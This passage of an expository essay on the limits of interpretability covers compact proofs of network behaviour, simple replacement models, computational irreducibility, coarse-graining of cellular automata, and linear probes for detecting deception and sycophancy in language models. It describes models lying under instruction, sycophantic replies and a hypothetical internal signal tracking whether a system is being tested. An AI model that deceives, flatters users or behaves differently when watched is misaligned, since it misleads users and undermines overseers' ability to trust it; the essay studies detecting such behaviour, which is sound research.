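*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends this research to other operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling a set of objects. It proposes that networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Later researchers studied the same kind of network and concluded that it sorts shuffles into groups instead. There was evidence for both explanations, and researchers needed a better way to decide between them.

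### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose judging an explanation of a network by whether it shortens a proof that the network is right on at least a certain percentage of all inputs. Running the network on every input would prove this, but that takes a great deal of computation. Someone who understands the network should be able to skip much of it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, because an inaccurate explanation gives a weaker guarantee and a complicated one takes longer to check.

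Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right on an average of 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Each network's single attention head gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. The network then copied whatever it attended to, so it nearly always output the largest number.

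The team wrote 102 proof strategies, which used this account to different degrees. One relies on the output depending on a weighted average of the numbers in the input. If the network is right whenever the remaining positions all hold the same number, it is also right when they hold a mixture of those numbers, so the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Strategies that need less computation also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

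| Proof strategy | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group together numbers well below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also reduce attention to a simple pattern based on size | 4 million | 67.5% |

Using a little understanding of the networks reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million, while lowering the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation further lowered the guarantee much more. The networks' actual accuracy did not change, so the lower guarantees reflect gaps in the explanation. Proofs that relied on the simple attention pattern tended to give better guarantees for networks that followed it more closely.

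The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call *structureless noise*, small irregularities in the weights that no one can explain. A proof has to cover the case where these irregularities combine in the worst possible way. If a thousand errors of 0.001 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.03, but in the worst case they add up to 1. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and when the team simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors cancel out. If so, a short description of a network could be nearly right without anyone having a short proof that it is.

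Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to the dispute about shuffles. They studied networks that combine shuffles of five objects and found a structure that both earlier accounts had missed. The matrices rearrange a small set of points, as rotating a tetrahedron rearranges its corners. A proof based on this structure ran three times faster than checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier accounts gave no useful guarantee. This is a good reason to prefer the new explanation, although more than half of the networks still lack a strong guarantee. Wu and colleagues also report that another team used an understanding of modular addition to bound a network's error in time proportional to the network's size.

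Researchers have had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate the process for a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. It uses a *crosscoder*, a tool that rewrites the activations of many layers as combinations of shared patterns called features. The proof treats each unit as if it responded to one feature, so any contribution from other features counts as an error. With an ordinary crosscoder, the feature that contributed most to a unit accounted for only about 30% of the total contribution on average.

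Retraining the crosscoder to concentrate on single features raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. In the second layer, keeping only the largest feature for each unit preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, up from 10% before retraining. The method gave a useful guarantee for individual layers, but the errors were still too large to give one for the whole model. The model is tiny by current standards, so compact proofs are still far from able to certify the systems people use. They also require an exact definition of a right answer, which exists for addition but not for tasks like writing a good children's story.

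### Simple models that are just as accurate

If a complex model is hard to explain, a simple one may be able to replace it. Rudin and her colleague Lesia Semenova argue that for many datasets, a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one. They reason that when the Rashomon set, the set of almost equally good models, is large, it is likely to include a simple one. They expect the set to be large when outcomes are noisy, because no model can predict the noise and so many models do about equally well. Whether someone will repay a loan or be arrested again depends on many things that aren't in any record, so a simple model has the best chance of matching a complex one in cases like these.

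*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows how a simple model can even do better than a more flexible one. Suppose two hospitals share the same straight-line relationship between test results and risk, but each also has a curved pattern of its own. A flexible model trained at one hospital learns the line and that hospital's curve, while a linear model learns only the line. If the curve at the other hospital has the same shape but is 30% as strong, the flexible model has an extra squared error of 0.7² = 0.49 there, compared with 0.3² = 0.09 for the linear model. If it is 80% as strong, the extra error is 0.04 for the flexible model and 0.64 for the linear one. The linear model is more accurate whenever the second hospital's curve is less than half as strong as the first's.

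The result assumes that both hospitals have the same mix of patients and exactly the same line. Lin and colleagues point out that a linear model can also fail if the straight-line relationship changes. For example, the link between asthma and low risk could change if a hospital stopped giving asthmatics extra treatment. They also find no reason to give up a complex pattern that stays the same everywhere.

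The comparisons in earlier sections gave mixed results. On Blattner and colleagues' credit files, a simple model limited to five variables predicted clearly worse than the complex one, but in another comparison an interpretable model came close to the black box. On Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data, the tree fitted to the network was much more accurate than the tree learned directly from the records, so there was a good simple model that the standard method had missed. No one has found a simple model that comes close to large networks at translating text or recognising objects in photographs.

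A simple model with the same accuracy does not show that the complex one was degenerate. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes/no cases can disagree on up to 20% of them. Using the simple model instead makes it unnecessary to explain the complex one, which is often the best outcome, but it does little to explain why the complex model gave Steve his limit.

### Would anyone build a degenerate network?

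Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that valuable networks are very unlikely to be degenerate. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, it should have been possible to build something far smaller and more efficient. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if programmers could use simple rules to determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, they would have solved the problem long ago.

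This argument has some merit. Companies spend enormous sums on running large models, so they have good reason to look for smaller ones. Compression saves them a useful amount, but nobody has reduced terabytes to a kilobyte. The argument is incomplete, though, because a system with a short description may not have a small, efficient program. "Choose the move that gives the best result if both players play perfectly from now on" describes perfect chess in one sentence, but no computer could carry it out by searching every line of play. A large network could be valuable because it quickly approximates something that is easy to state but very slow to compute.

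The argument also assumes that people would have found the small program. One line of code could replace the 226,000 weights in Nanda and colleagues' network, but training doesn't search for the shortest equivalent program. It adjusts the weights of a network whose size the engineers chose. These engineers already knew the line of code, but if they hadn't, they might have gone on using the network for years.

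A better reason to doubt that a paragraph could describe a language model is that the model has to reproduce many unrelated facts. Suppose it correctly answers a million unrelated questions, and each answer carries ten bits. By the counting argument, no description much shorter than ten million bits could contain all the answers, and a one-kilobyte paragraph holds only 8,000. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* similarly argues that language models are hard to interpret because of what they learn, not because they are made of large matrices, so any system that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would also be hard to interpret at first. This seems right, but ten million bits is only about a millionth of the size of a one-terabyte model. The facts rule out a one-paragraph description, but they don't show that the model needs to be anywhere near its full size. They may also be the easy part to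 explain, since a list of capital cities, for example, is easy to understand even when it is long.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that compression loses rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a fair objection to approximate summaries, but it doesn't apply to a true degenerate case, where the short description is correct for every input.

### Rules and expert systems

Cheng reaches a stronger conclusion, that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones nobody can explain. He offers a proof by contradiction: a complete set of readable rules for a language model would be an expert system, but expert systems are weaker than language models.

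The proof uses "expert system" to mean any set of readable rules in one step and, in the next, the programs that engineers wrote from the 1980s onwards by interviewing experts. The failure of those programs is weak evidence about rules that no expert could have dictated, such as the trigonometric method in the addition network. Cheng grants that a thick enough manual could in theory list every rule for a skill like butchering an ox. He considers this impossible in practice, but a practical difficulty does not establish the contradiction his proof needs.

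Cheng attributes the difficulty to language and logic being discrete while networks are continuous. But a network on a digital computer is discrete too, because each weight takes one of a finite number of values, and transformers with only two possible values per weight still learned modular addition. His stronger argument is that the parts of a network influence one another in too many ways for people to follow, which is a claim about human limits and so belongs to premise 2.

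Cheng also tries to rule out getting help from machines. He cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem against the idea that a language model could explain itself. By that theorem, a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove every true statement of arithmetic. The theorem still allows a program to contain a complete description of itself, and programmers have written many that print their own source code. He also objects that if a larger system explains the model, someone must then explain the larger system. But, as in ARC's plan, people might need to understand only the program that checks the explanation.

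### Programs in general and trained networks

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a forum post, argues more generally that impossibility results about some possible programs need not apply to the programs we have. No method can prove how every program will behave, yet engineers routinely prove important properties of particular ones, including parts of operating systems. The post concedes that a network's weights could in principle hide deceptive behaviour so well that no one could ever detect it, as good encryption hides a message. But it argues that such perfectly hidden structure is unlikely in trained networks, because training has to be able to find them through gradual improvement.

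The comparison with verified software is imperfect because engineers usually write such software to be easy to verify, while training puts no such pressure on a network's weights. Training can still favour structure for other reasons, as it did through weight decay in the addition network. The post's author claims only that the hopeful possibilities are plausible enough to defeat an argument that interpretability can never work, not that any of them is more likely than not.

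The author also points to a measure of complexity based on how precisely training has to set the weights to keep the loss low. On modular addition, the measure closely matched what researchers already knew about the complexity of the memorised and general solutions. One commenter replied that measurements on larger, more realistic networks were promising but not yet reliable. If they become reliable, researchers could estimate how complex a network is before anyone has explained it.

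Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are also optimistic that regularities lie beneath the complexity of trained networks. They note that researchers can record every weight, example and update during training. But they expect a theory that predicts averages, such as how a network's error falls as the network grows, and they say it should not try to describe everything. Laws about averages could hold even for a network whose individual outputs have no short description, just as the ideal gas law holds for a gas whose molecules nobody could list.

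## Predicting a complex system without simulating it

A short description of a system, such as the one-sentence definition of perfect chess, is little help with prediction if working out its consequences takes too long. Computing time is therefore an obstacle to explaining complex systems, as is the length of the description. Even someone who knows the exact rule a system follows may have no faster way to find out what it will do than to run it.

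### Short rules without shortcuts

The simplest examples are *cellular automata*, which are rows or grids of cells that all update at the same time according to the same rule. In an *elementary* cellular automaton, each cell in a row is either 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Rule 110 gets its name from the bottom row of this table, because 01101110 is 110 in binary:

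| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the row starts with a single 1 and every other cell is 0, the first seven steps are:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00000001 |
| 1 | 00000011 |
| 2 | 00000111 |
| 3 | 00001101 |
| 4 | 00011111 |
| 5 | 00110001 |
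| 6 | 01110011 |
| 7 | 11010111 |

For example, the middle of the three 1s at step 2 has a 1 on either side, so it becomes 0 at step 3. Each step is easy to compute, but it is hard to see how to skip any. Under Rule 128, by contrast, a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step, so a block of 1s loses one cell at each end at every step. We can therefore calculate, without running the automaton, that a block of 1,001 cells has 1,001 − 2*t* cells left after *t* steps and disappears at step 501.

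The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if there is no shortcut for predicting its later states. The fastest way to find the state of an irreducible system after a million steps is to compute a million steps (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*). Wolfram hypothesised from numerical experiments that most cellular automata with complex behaviour are irreducible.

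Irreducibility is difficult to prove. The main evidence that rule 110 is irreducible is that it is *universal*, meaning it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. A method that could always tell whether a pattern will die out could therefore tell whether any given computer program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no method can do that. This rules out a general shortcut to the distant future. It doesn't prove that every forecast of a million steps needs a million steps of work, and some starting rows, such as all zeros, are trivial to predict.

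Computer scientists can show more precisely that forecasts over a fixed time are hard. A problem is *P-complete* if a computer can solve it in a reasonable time and every other problem of that kind can be translated into it. If many processors working in parallel could solve one P-complete problem far faster than a single processor, they could do the same for all the others, which most researchers consider unlikely. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (2026) proves that prediction is P-complete for a grid in which each cell copies the majority of its four neighbours. The proof builds logic circuits out of cells, so that predicting one cell means working out a circuit's output. The main difficulty was getting signals to cross on a flat grid, which the proof solves by encoding them in their arrival times.

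Irreducibility differs from high Kolmogorov complexity, which depends only on the length of the shortest program. "Run rule 110 for a million steps from a single 1" is a short description of a very long row of cells, however long it takes to carry out. A table of 1,024 coin tosses almost certainly has no short description, but looking up an entry takes almost no time.

Irreducibility also differs from *chaos*, in which tiny errors in measuring the starting state grow until they ruin the forecast. Chaos limits many weather forecasts to about two weeks (Beckage, Gross and Kauffman, 2011, *The limits to prediction in ecological systems*). Better measurements would improve forecasts of a chaotic system, but they wouldn't help us predict rule 110, because we already know its starting row exactly.

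### AI agents and their environments

A trained network produces a single output in a fixed number of steps, so an engineer can find that output by running the network. Prediction is harder when the network controls an *agent*, a system that acts, observes the result and acts again. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from 2022, argues that future AI agents as capable as people will probably be irreducible when they interact with their environments. The most efficient way to predict such an agent, according to the post, would then be to run it in exactly the environment in question, and studying its internal workings in detail would not be a reliable alternative.

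The post bases this on an analogy with biology. Beckage and colleagues argue that ecological systems are irreducible for three reasons. Nobody can list in advance which features of an environment will matter to a species, species affect one another in too many ways, and living things create new possibilities, as trees did for the animals that live in them. The post suggests that all three also apply to advanced AI. This is plausible for an agent that can write software or set up a business, but neither source proves that its systems are irreducible. Ecologists also disagree about ecological systems. Pennekamp (2017) contrasts Beckage and colleagues' position with work showing that models based on ecological mechanisms can predict precisely and accurately.

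The post says that the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain, failed because brains are irreducible. But the critics it quotes said that the project had sidelined researchers who study thought and behaviour, and that it was far too early to attempt a simulation on that scale. Those problems could make a project fail whether or not brains are irreducible.

The post presents *coarse-graining* as more promising. This method replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables, each summarising many details. The post argues that coarse models should hold up in new situations if their basic assumptions are right, but that they can answer only a narrow range of questions. Many predict only the direction of a change, such as higher voter turnout during a national crisis. Fisher's principle in biology is a rare exception. It makes the precise prediction that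 most sexually reproducing species will have about as many male offspring as female, but this is only one of an animal's countless traits. The post therefore recommends simple safety measures, such as limiting what an AI system can do.

One commenter replied that coarse predictions may be all that people need. Someone who knew roughly how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, worked could predict that it would win, even though nobody can predict its individual moves without running it. Similarly, researchers might find a signal inside an AI system that tracks whether the system is still in a test environment, and discover that changing the signal makes the system behave very differently. The commenter admitted that this example was unrealistically optimistic, but could not see how irreducibility ruled it out.

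The commenter is right that we can predict some things about a system without predicting every detail. But even a yes-or-no question can be hard to answer. No method can determine, for every starting row, whether a pattern in rule 110 ever dies out. Whether an agent will ever do something dangerous could be a similar question. The prediction about AlphaZero is easier because it concerns a tendency that shows up in game after game.

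Dean Ball, in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, applies irreducibility to explanation as well as prediction. He quotes Wolfram's claim that requiring machine learning to produce understandable systems would deny it the power of irreducible processes, and that we cannot expect a "global human-level explanation" of what the resulting systems do. But Nanda and colleagues worked out the method their addition network uses, even though the network wasn't required to be understandable. One small network doesn't refute a claim about large ones, but it shows that training without this requirement can produce a method people can understand.

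Beckage and colleagues observe that ecologists can often explain an event afterwards by tracing the chain of interactions that led to it, even if nobody could have predicted it. Irreducibility is therefore a greater obstacle to forecasting what an agent will do next year than to explaining a decision it has already made.

### Why averaging works for a gas

The standard example of a strong correlate in a very complex system is the *ideal gas law*, which relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature, volume and number of molecules. According to *Prediction* (2010), an office contains about 10²⁵ molecules, and each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* gives theoretical evidence that such details are hard to compute, using a simplified gas whose particles move and collide on a grid. Yet the ideal gas law lets anyone with a thermometer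 calculate the pressure in the office, given its volume and the number of molecules.

The calculation works because pressure depends on the molecules only through an average. Imagine a molecule of mass *m* moving back and forth along a box of length *L* at speed *v*. It hits one end wall every 2*L*/*v* seconds and transfers momentum of 2*mv* each time, so it exerts an average force of *mv*²/*L* on that wall. Adding up *N* molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure:

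*P* = *Nm*⟨*v*²⟩/*V*

Here, *V* is the volume of the box and ⟨*v*²⟩ is the average of *v*² over all the molecules. The temperature *T* measures the same average, because *m*⟨*v*²⟩ = *kT*, where *k* is a constant. Substituting this into the formula gives the gas law, *PV* = *NkT*, which doesn't include the positions or individual speeds of the 10²⁵ molecules.

The average is also extremely steady. If each of 100 molecules is equally likely to be in either half of a room, the number in the left half will typically differ from 50 by about 5, an error of 10%. For *N* molecules, the typical error is 1/√*N*. For 10²⁵ molecules, this is about 3 parts in 10 trillion, far too small to notice.

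For the total to be this steady, it must have many parts, no single part can dominate it, and the parts must be nearly independent of one another. Suppose we average a million quantities that each vary by about the same amount. If they are independent, the average varies only 0.1% as much as each quantity does. If every pair has a correlation of 1%, the average varies 10% as much, and adding more quantities barely reduces this. In a gas, the molecules must also mix well enough for the average to be the same throughout the container, because a single temperature can't describe a gas that is much hotter on one side than the other.

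Finally, the question must depend only on the average. We can use the gas law to calculate the force on a wall, but not where a particular molecule will be in a minute.

### Why a forest is harder

Beckage and colleagues compare the gas law to predicting the mix of species in a forest. When an old tree falls, it leaves a gap in the canopy. Which species fills the gap depends on nearby seeds, shade, competition and many other things. It may be impossible to predict which species will fill a particular gap, but ecologists can still predict roughly how common each species will be across the forest.

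The comparison with a gas is limited because trees mostly affect their neighbours and don't mix as gas molecules do. Suppose a forest has 100 gaps and oaks have a 30% chance of filling each one. If the gaps are independent, oaks will fill about 30, with a typical error of about 5. But if seeds fall close to their parent trees, the gaps might instead fill in four independent clumps of 25, with oaks having a 30% chance of taking each whole clump. The expected number is still 30, but the typical error rises to about 23 because there are only four independent outcomes to average.

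Beckage and colleagues describe most ecological systems as "small-to-middle-number systems". A forest has too many interacting parts to track individually, but its independent parts are too few and too uneven for averages to be as reliable as they are in a gas. *The limited upside of interpretability* relies on this passage to warn that coarse predictions about AI will be limited.

In *More complex complexity*, Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues (2012) add that individual organisms differ even within a species. One tree may flower earlier than another of the same species in the same conditions, which could help it fill a gap or expose it to a late frost. The rules can also change as organisms evolve. Beckage and colleagues expect coarse-graining to work best in physics, where the rules are fixed, and to lose more information in biology and even more in human societies.

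Training adjusts the billions of weights in a large neural network to work together, and some matter much more than others, so they aren't interchangeable like gas molecules of the same kind. Laws about averages, like the ones Simon and colleagues hope to find, may still hold for some properties of networks. Researchers have to check each property, because a large number of weights doesn't guarantee that such a law holds.

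### Coarse-graining cellular automata

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether complex automata have simpler large-scale behaviour. They did not assume that the right summary would be an average. Instead, they searched for any summary that followed an exact rule of its own:

1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells.
2. For every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, run the automaton for *N* steps and record the new contents of the middle block.
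3. Give each possible block a label, using fewer labels than there are blocks.
4. Check whether the labels of three neighbouring blocks always determine the new label of the middle one.

If the check succeeds, the labels form a new, coarser automaton. Running the original automaton and then labelling the result gives the same answer as labelling the starting row and then running the coarse automaton. If the check fails, the researchers try other labels or another block size.

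Israeli and Goldenfeld's best example is rule 146, which produces a pattern that looks random. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours are 001, 100 or 111, and otherwise becomes 0. They grouped the cells into blocks of three, labelling a block 1 if it was 111 and 0 otherwise. These labels follow rule 128, under which runs of 1s shrink steadily.

We can see why by working backwards. Three neighbouring cells can become 1 together only if the five cells that determine them contain three overlapping combinations from 001, 100 and 111. Neither 001 nor 100 can start such a sequence, so all five cells must be 1. Similarly, five 1s in a row require seven at the previous step, and seven require nine. A block is therefore 111 after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were 111 at the start, which is rule 128.

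This summary is exact but discards a great deal. It gives seven of the eight possible blocks the same label, although swapping one of these blocks for another can change the detailed pattern over an ever wider area. It also soon becomes uninformative. If each cell starts as 0 or 1 at random, an eighth of the blocks are 111. The share falls to one in 512 after three steps and about one in 33,000 after six. From then on, the coarse automaton correctly predicts that almost every block has the label 0, while the detailed pattern may remain as complicated as before.

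Some simplified models keep the information people care about. Rule 184 is a simple model of a one-lane road, in which a 1 is a car that moves right whenever the next space is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the spaces in pairs and labelled each pair with the number of cars it held. The resulting automaton shows where the road is empty, where traffic flows freely and where it is jammed. It leaves out which of the two spaces a car occupies, which would rarely matter to someone planning a journey.

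Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They did not know whether the other 16 (rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and other symmetric versions) lacked a summary or whether the search had been too limited. The number of useful ways to assign two labels to blocks of cells grows from 14 for blocks of two to 65,534 for blocks of four and over four billion for blocks of five, so checking a proposed summary can be much easier than finding one. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020) proposes a better search method.

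The total of 240 includes summaries of very different value. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, and its simplest coarse version predicts only that the pattern 01010 will not appear after the starting row. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so if we label it 1 and every other block of five cells 0, all the labels are 0 after the first coarse step. *Prediction* nevertheless describes rule 110 as relatively simple and predictable from a coarse-grained perspective. Other summaries of rule 110 keep much more detail, such as one that uses 63 labels for the 64 possible blocks of six cells, but they do not make the rule easy to predict.

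Israeli and Goldenfeld gave a better example in their longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. The example is a universal automaton with 14 possible values per cell, whose designers had left part of its rule unspecified. One way of completing the rule allows a coarse version with four labels, in which each cell's label never changes. This version tracks three kinds of lasting structure in the original pattern but omits the more complicated details. An irreducible system can therefore have large-scale features that are easy to predict, although the researchers chose part of this rule themselves.

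The 2006 paper also distinguishes two kinds of lost information. Some differences between blocks disappear within a few steps, so ignoring them does not affect any long-term forecast. Other differences continue to affect the detailed pattern but never change the summary. A simple automaton can summarise a complex one because it ignores this second kind, but as a result some questions about the original cannot be answered from the summary.

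Based on further experiments, Israeli and Goldenfeld conjectured that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse version if the blocks are large enough. They could not prove this, and many of the summaries they counted were as uninformative as the one for 01010. If they are right, finding some exact summary of a complex system would not be much of an achievement, and the hard part would be finding one that helps us answer a useful question.

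### When a few variables are enough

The check in Israeli and Goldenfeld's procedure applies to any system that changes over time. A summary's future can be predicted from the summary alone if its next value depends only on its present value. Let *f*(*x*) be the state that follows *x*, and let *S*(*x*) be the summary of *x*. Whenever *S*(*x*) = *S*(*y*), the states that follow *x* and *y* must also have the same summary, so that *S*(*f*(*x*)) = *S*(*f*(*y*)).

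Suppose rabbits never die, each adult pair produces one young pair every month, and young pairs become adults after a month. The current number of pairs is not enough to predict next month's total, because ten adult pairs will become twenty pairs, but ten young pairs will still be ten pairs.

The numbers of young and adult pairs together pass the test. If there are *y* young pairs and *a* adult pairs this month, there will be *a* young pairs and *y* + *a* adult pairs next month. Starting with ten young pairs and no adults, the totals over the next four months are 10, 20, 30 and 50. These two numbers are therefore enough to forecast the population indefinitely, with no information about individual rabbits.

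Few real summaries pass the test perfectly, and many systems involve chance. A weaker version requires only that the present summary give the probabilities of the next one, with an error small enough for the purpose. Small errors may build up over many steps, so a summary that predicts tomorrow well may be useless for predicting next year. For an AI agent, the summary must also include anything in the environment that affects the agent's later actions.

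A useful summary must pass the test and also answer the question someone is asking. The labels for 01010 pass perfectly but are almost useless. The two counts of rabbits give the size of the population but not where the rabbits are. A summary that passes under one set of conditions can fail under another. If food ran short, the number of births would depend on how much each pair had to eat, and the two counts would no longer pass.

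## Simple signals inside neural networks

A trained network may contain signals that correlate strongly with its behaviour. For example, a simple signal in its activations may track whether its next answer will be a lie. In a language model, each position in the text has a list of activations, called the *residual stream*, that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers can record these numbers and search them for such signals.

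### How a linear probe works

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of activations that predicts a property of a text. To build one for deception, researchers collect texts labelled honest or deceptive, run the network on each, and record the activations at one layer. They choose weights that give the deceptive texts higher scores, and test those weights on new texts.

Suppose a layer has only two units. Three honest texts produce the activations (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 4), and three deceptive texts produce (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2). The averages are (2, 4) for the honest texts and (5, 2) for the deceptive ones. The simplest method subtracts the honest average from the deceptive one and uses the result, (3, −2), as the weights. A text's score is three times its first activation minus twice its second. The honest texts score −3, −4 and 1, and the deceptive ones score 10, 9 and 14, so any cutoff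 between 1 and 9 separates the two groups.

The probe may separate new texts less cleanly. If two honest texts score 2 and 8, and two deceptive texts score 7 and 11, the deceptive text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs. The probe's AUC, the measure used earlier to compare predictors with a black box, is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Another common method, *logistic regression*, adjusts the weights until they separate the training examples as well as possible. With either method, the probe is tiny compared with the network. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) fitted probes with 5,376 weights to a model with 27 billion parameters.

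### What a successful probe leaves open

A car's speedometer tracks the car's speed, but pushing the needle does not make the car go faster. If a mechanic fits larger wheels, the needle will read too low, because the speedometer works out the speed from how fast the wheels turn. In the same way, researchers may be able to read a signal that the network doesn't use, and a signal that tracks behaviour today may stop tracking it after a distribution shift. These claims need different evidence:

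| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Researchers can read the signal | Accurate predictions on new inputs, and better ones than the same method gives on an untrained network |
| The network uses the signal | The expected change in output when researchers change the signal, but not when they make an equally large change elsewhere |
| The signal will survive a distribution shift | Accurate predictions on inputs that differ from the training examples in the ways that future inputs will |

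Researchers test whether a network uses a signal by changing the signal partway through the calculation and letting the later layers continue. *Steering* adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations. In the two-unit example, adding (3, −2) to the average honest activations, (2, 4), gives (5, 2), the deceptive average. *Ablation* subtracts the part of the activations along the probe's direction, so every text scores zero.

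Any large change can disrupt a network, so researchers also need to test unrelated directions. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether a language model would call an external tool, before the model had written any reasoning. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task never reversed the decision. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), unrelated directions changed some final answers, but less often than the probe's direction did.

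A change that has no effect is harder to interpret. If a network has two routes to the same answer and researchers block one, the other may still produce the answer, even if the network normally uses both.

### Testing probes on unfamiliar text

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. For deception, they cut the last five words from each of 306 true facts and placed each unfinished fact after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be deceptive. The probes received only the activations on the unfinished fact, which was worded the same both times. Those activations could still reflect the instruction, because a language model's attention heads carry information forward from earlier text.

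They also trained probes to detect conversations with high stakes and *sycophantic* replies, which agree with a user's false claim. These are the best AUCs from the five probes they tried for each property:

| Property | New examples like the training data | Different kinds of example |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 on scenarios with identical answers; 0.706 on role-play with different answers |
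| High stakes | 0.996 | 0.774 on real conversations |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 on arithmetic |

Someone who had to pick a probe in advance might do worse, since different probes did best on different tests. The 0.992 is also less impressive than it looks, because that test had only 54 examples and, as in the training data, only the instructions distinguished honest from deceptive cases.

Bajwa and Poesio suspect that their model was too small, because an earlier team had reported 0.964 on the same role-play examples with a 70-billion-parameter model. Kumar's results suggest that using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem. He trained probes on Gemma 3 models of four sizes while they answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie. On new examples of this kind, the AUC was at least 0.998 for every size. For the largest model, it fell to 0.460 on role-play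 and 0.147 on statements that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. Reversing the scores on those statements would raise the AUC to 0.853, but a user would need labelled examples of such statements to know that the scores were backwards.

Kumar also found that in 29–41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. His probes flagged these cases as reliably as the real lies, so they seem to respond to the instruction, or to some intention it produces, whether or not the model lies. It is still unknown whether they would detect a lie that nobody had asked for.

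Some of the failures came from narrow training data. When the largest model wrote in unfamiliar styles, such as pirate speech or Shakespearean English, the ordinary probe did no better than chance. After Kumar added four styles to the training examples, the AUC on four other styles was 0.983. Broader training can make a correlate more reliable, but only tests can show whether it remains reliable under a different kind of shift.

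Kumar concludes that deception is not a single direction in the activations, partly because a probe restricted to the direction in which the activations vary most scored only 0.61–0.80. But that score shows only that the direction with the most variation doesn't separate the two groups well. The full probe scored 0.998 or more, and it also measures activations along one direction, as every linear probe does. The poor results on other datasets are better evidence that no single direction works for every kind of deception.

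### Judging a text and writing one

Bajwa and Poesio both read from the model and steered it. In one steering test, the model read a conversation and answered yes or no to whether the conversation had the property. An effect of 0 meant steering did not change the answer's probabilities, and 1 meant it changed them by as much as the normal difference between the two kinds of conversation. In the other test, the model wrote a reply under steering, and a separate language model rated how strongly the reply showed the property, from 1 to 10.

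On the real conversations, strong steering towards high stakes had an effect of 1.34 on the model's judgements, but the average rating of its replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On examples like the training data, the rating rose from 4.08 to 7.54. The later layers respond to this direction, but how much depends on the task and the text. Bajwa and Poesio chose which layers to steer by their effect on judgements, so they may have underestimated how much steering can affect writing. Each average covers only 24 replies, and they did not check the ratings against human ones.

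The best direction for detecting a property was not always the best for changing it. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression gave the best detector on unfamiliar examples overall, but the direction from the difference between averages changed the model's judgements more. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) gives a similar warning about probes that predict whether a model's final answer will be right.

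### The Jacobian lens

These probes depend on labels that researchers chose in advance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead looked for signals by measuring how activations affect the words a model produces. They work at Anthropic and studied the company's own Claude models.

Raising one activation in a middle layer by a tiny amount slightly changes the activations in the final layer, at that position in the text and at later ones. The *Jacobian*, ∂*h*_final/∂*h*, is the table of rates at which each final activation changes with each middle one, where *h* and *h*_final are the lists of activations in the middle and final layers. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand texts. Combining the average with the weights that turn final activations into word scores gives one direction for each word or word fragment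 in the model's vocabulary. Their *Jacobian lens* lists the words whose directions best match the current activations. These are words that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

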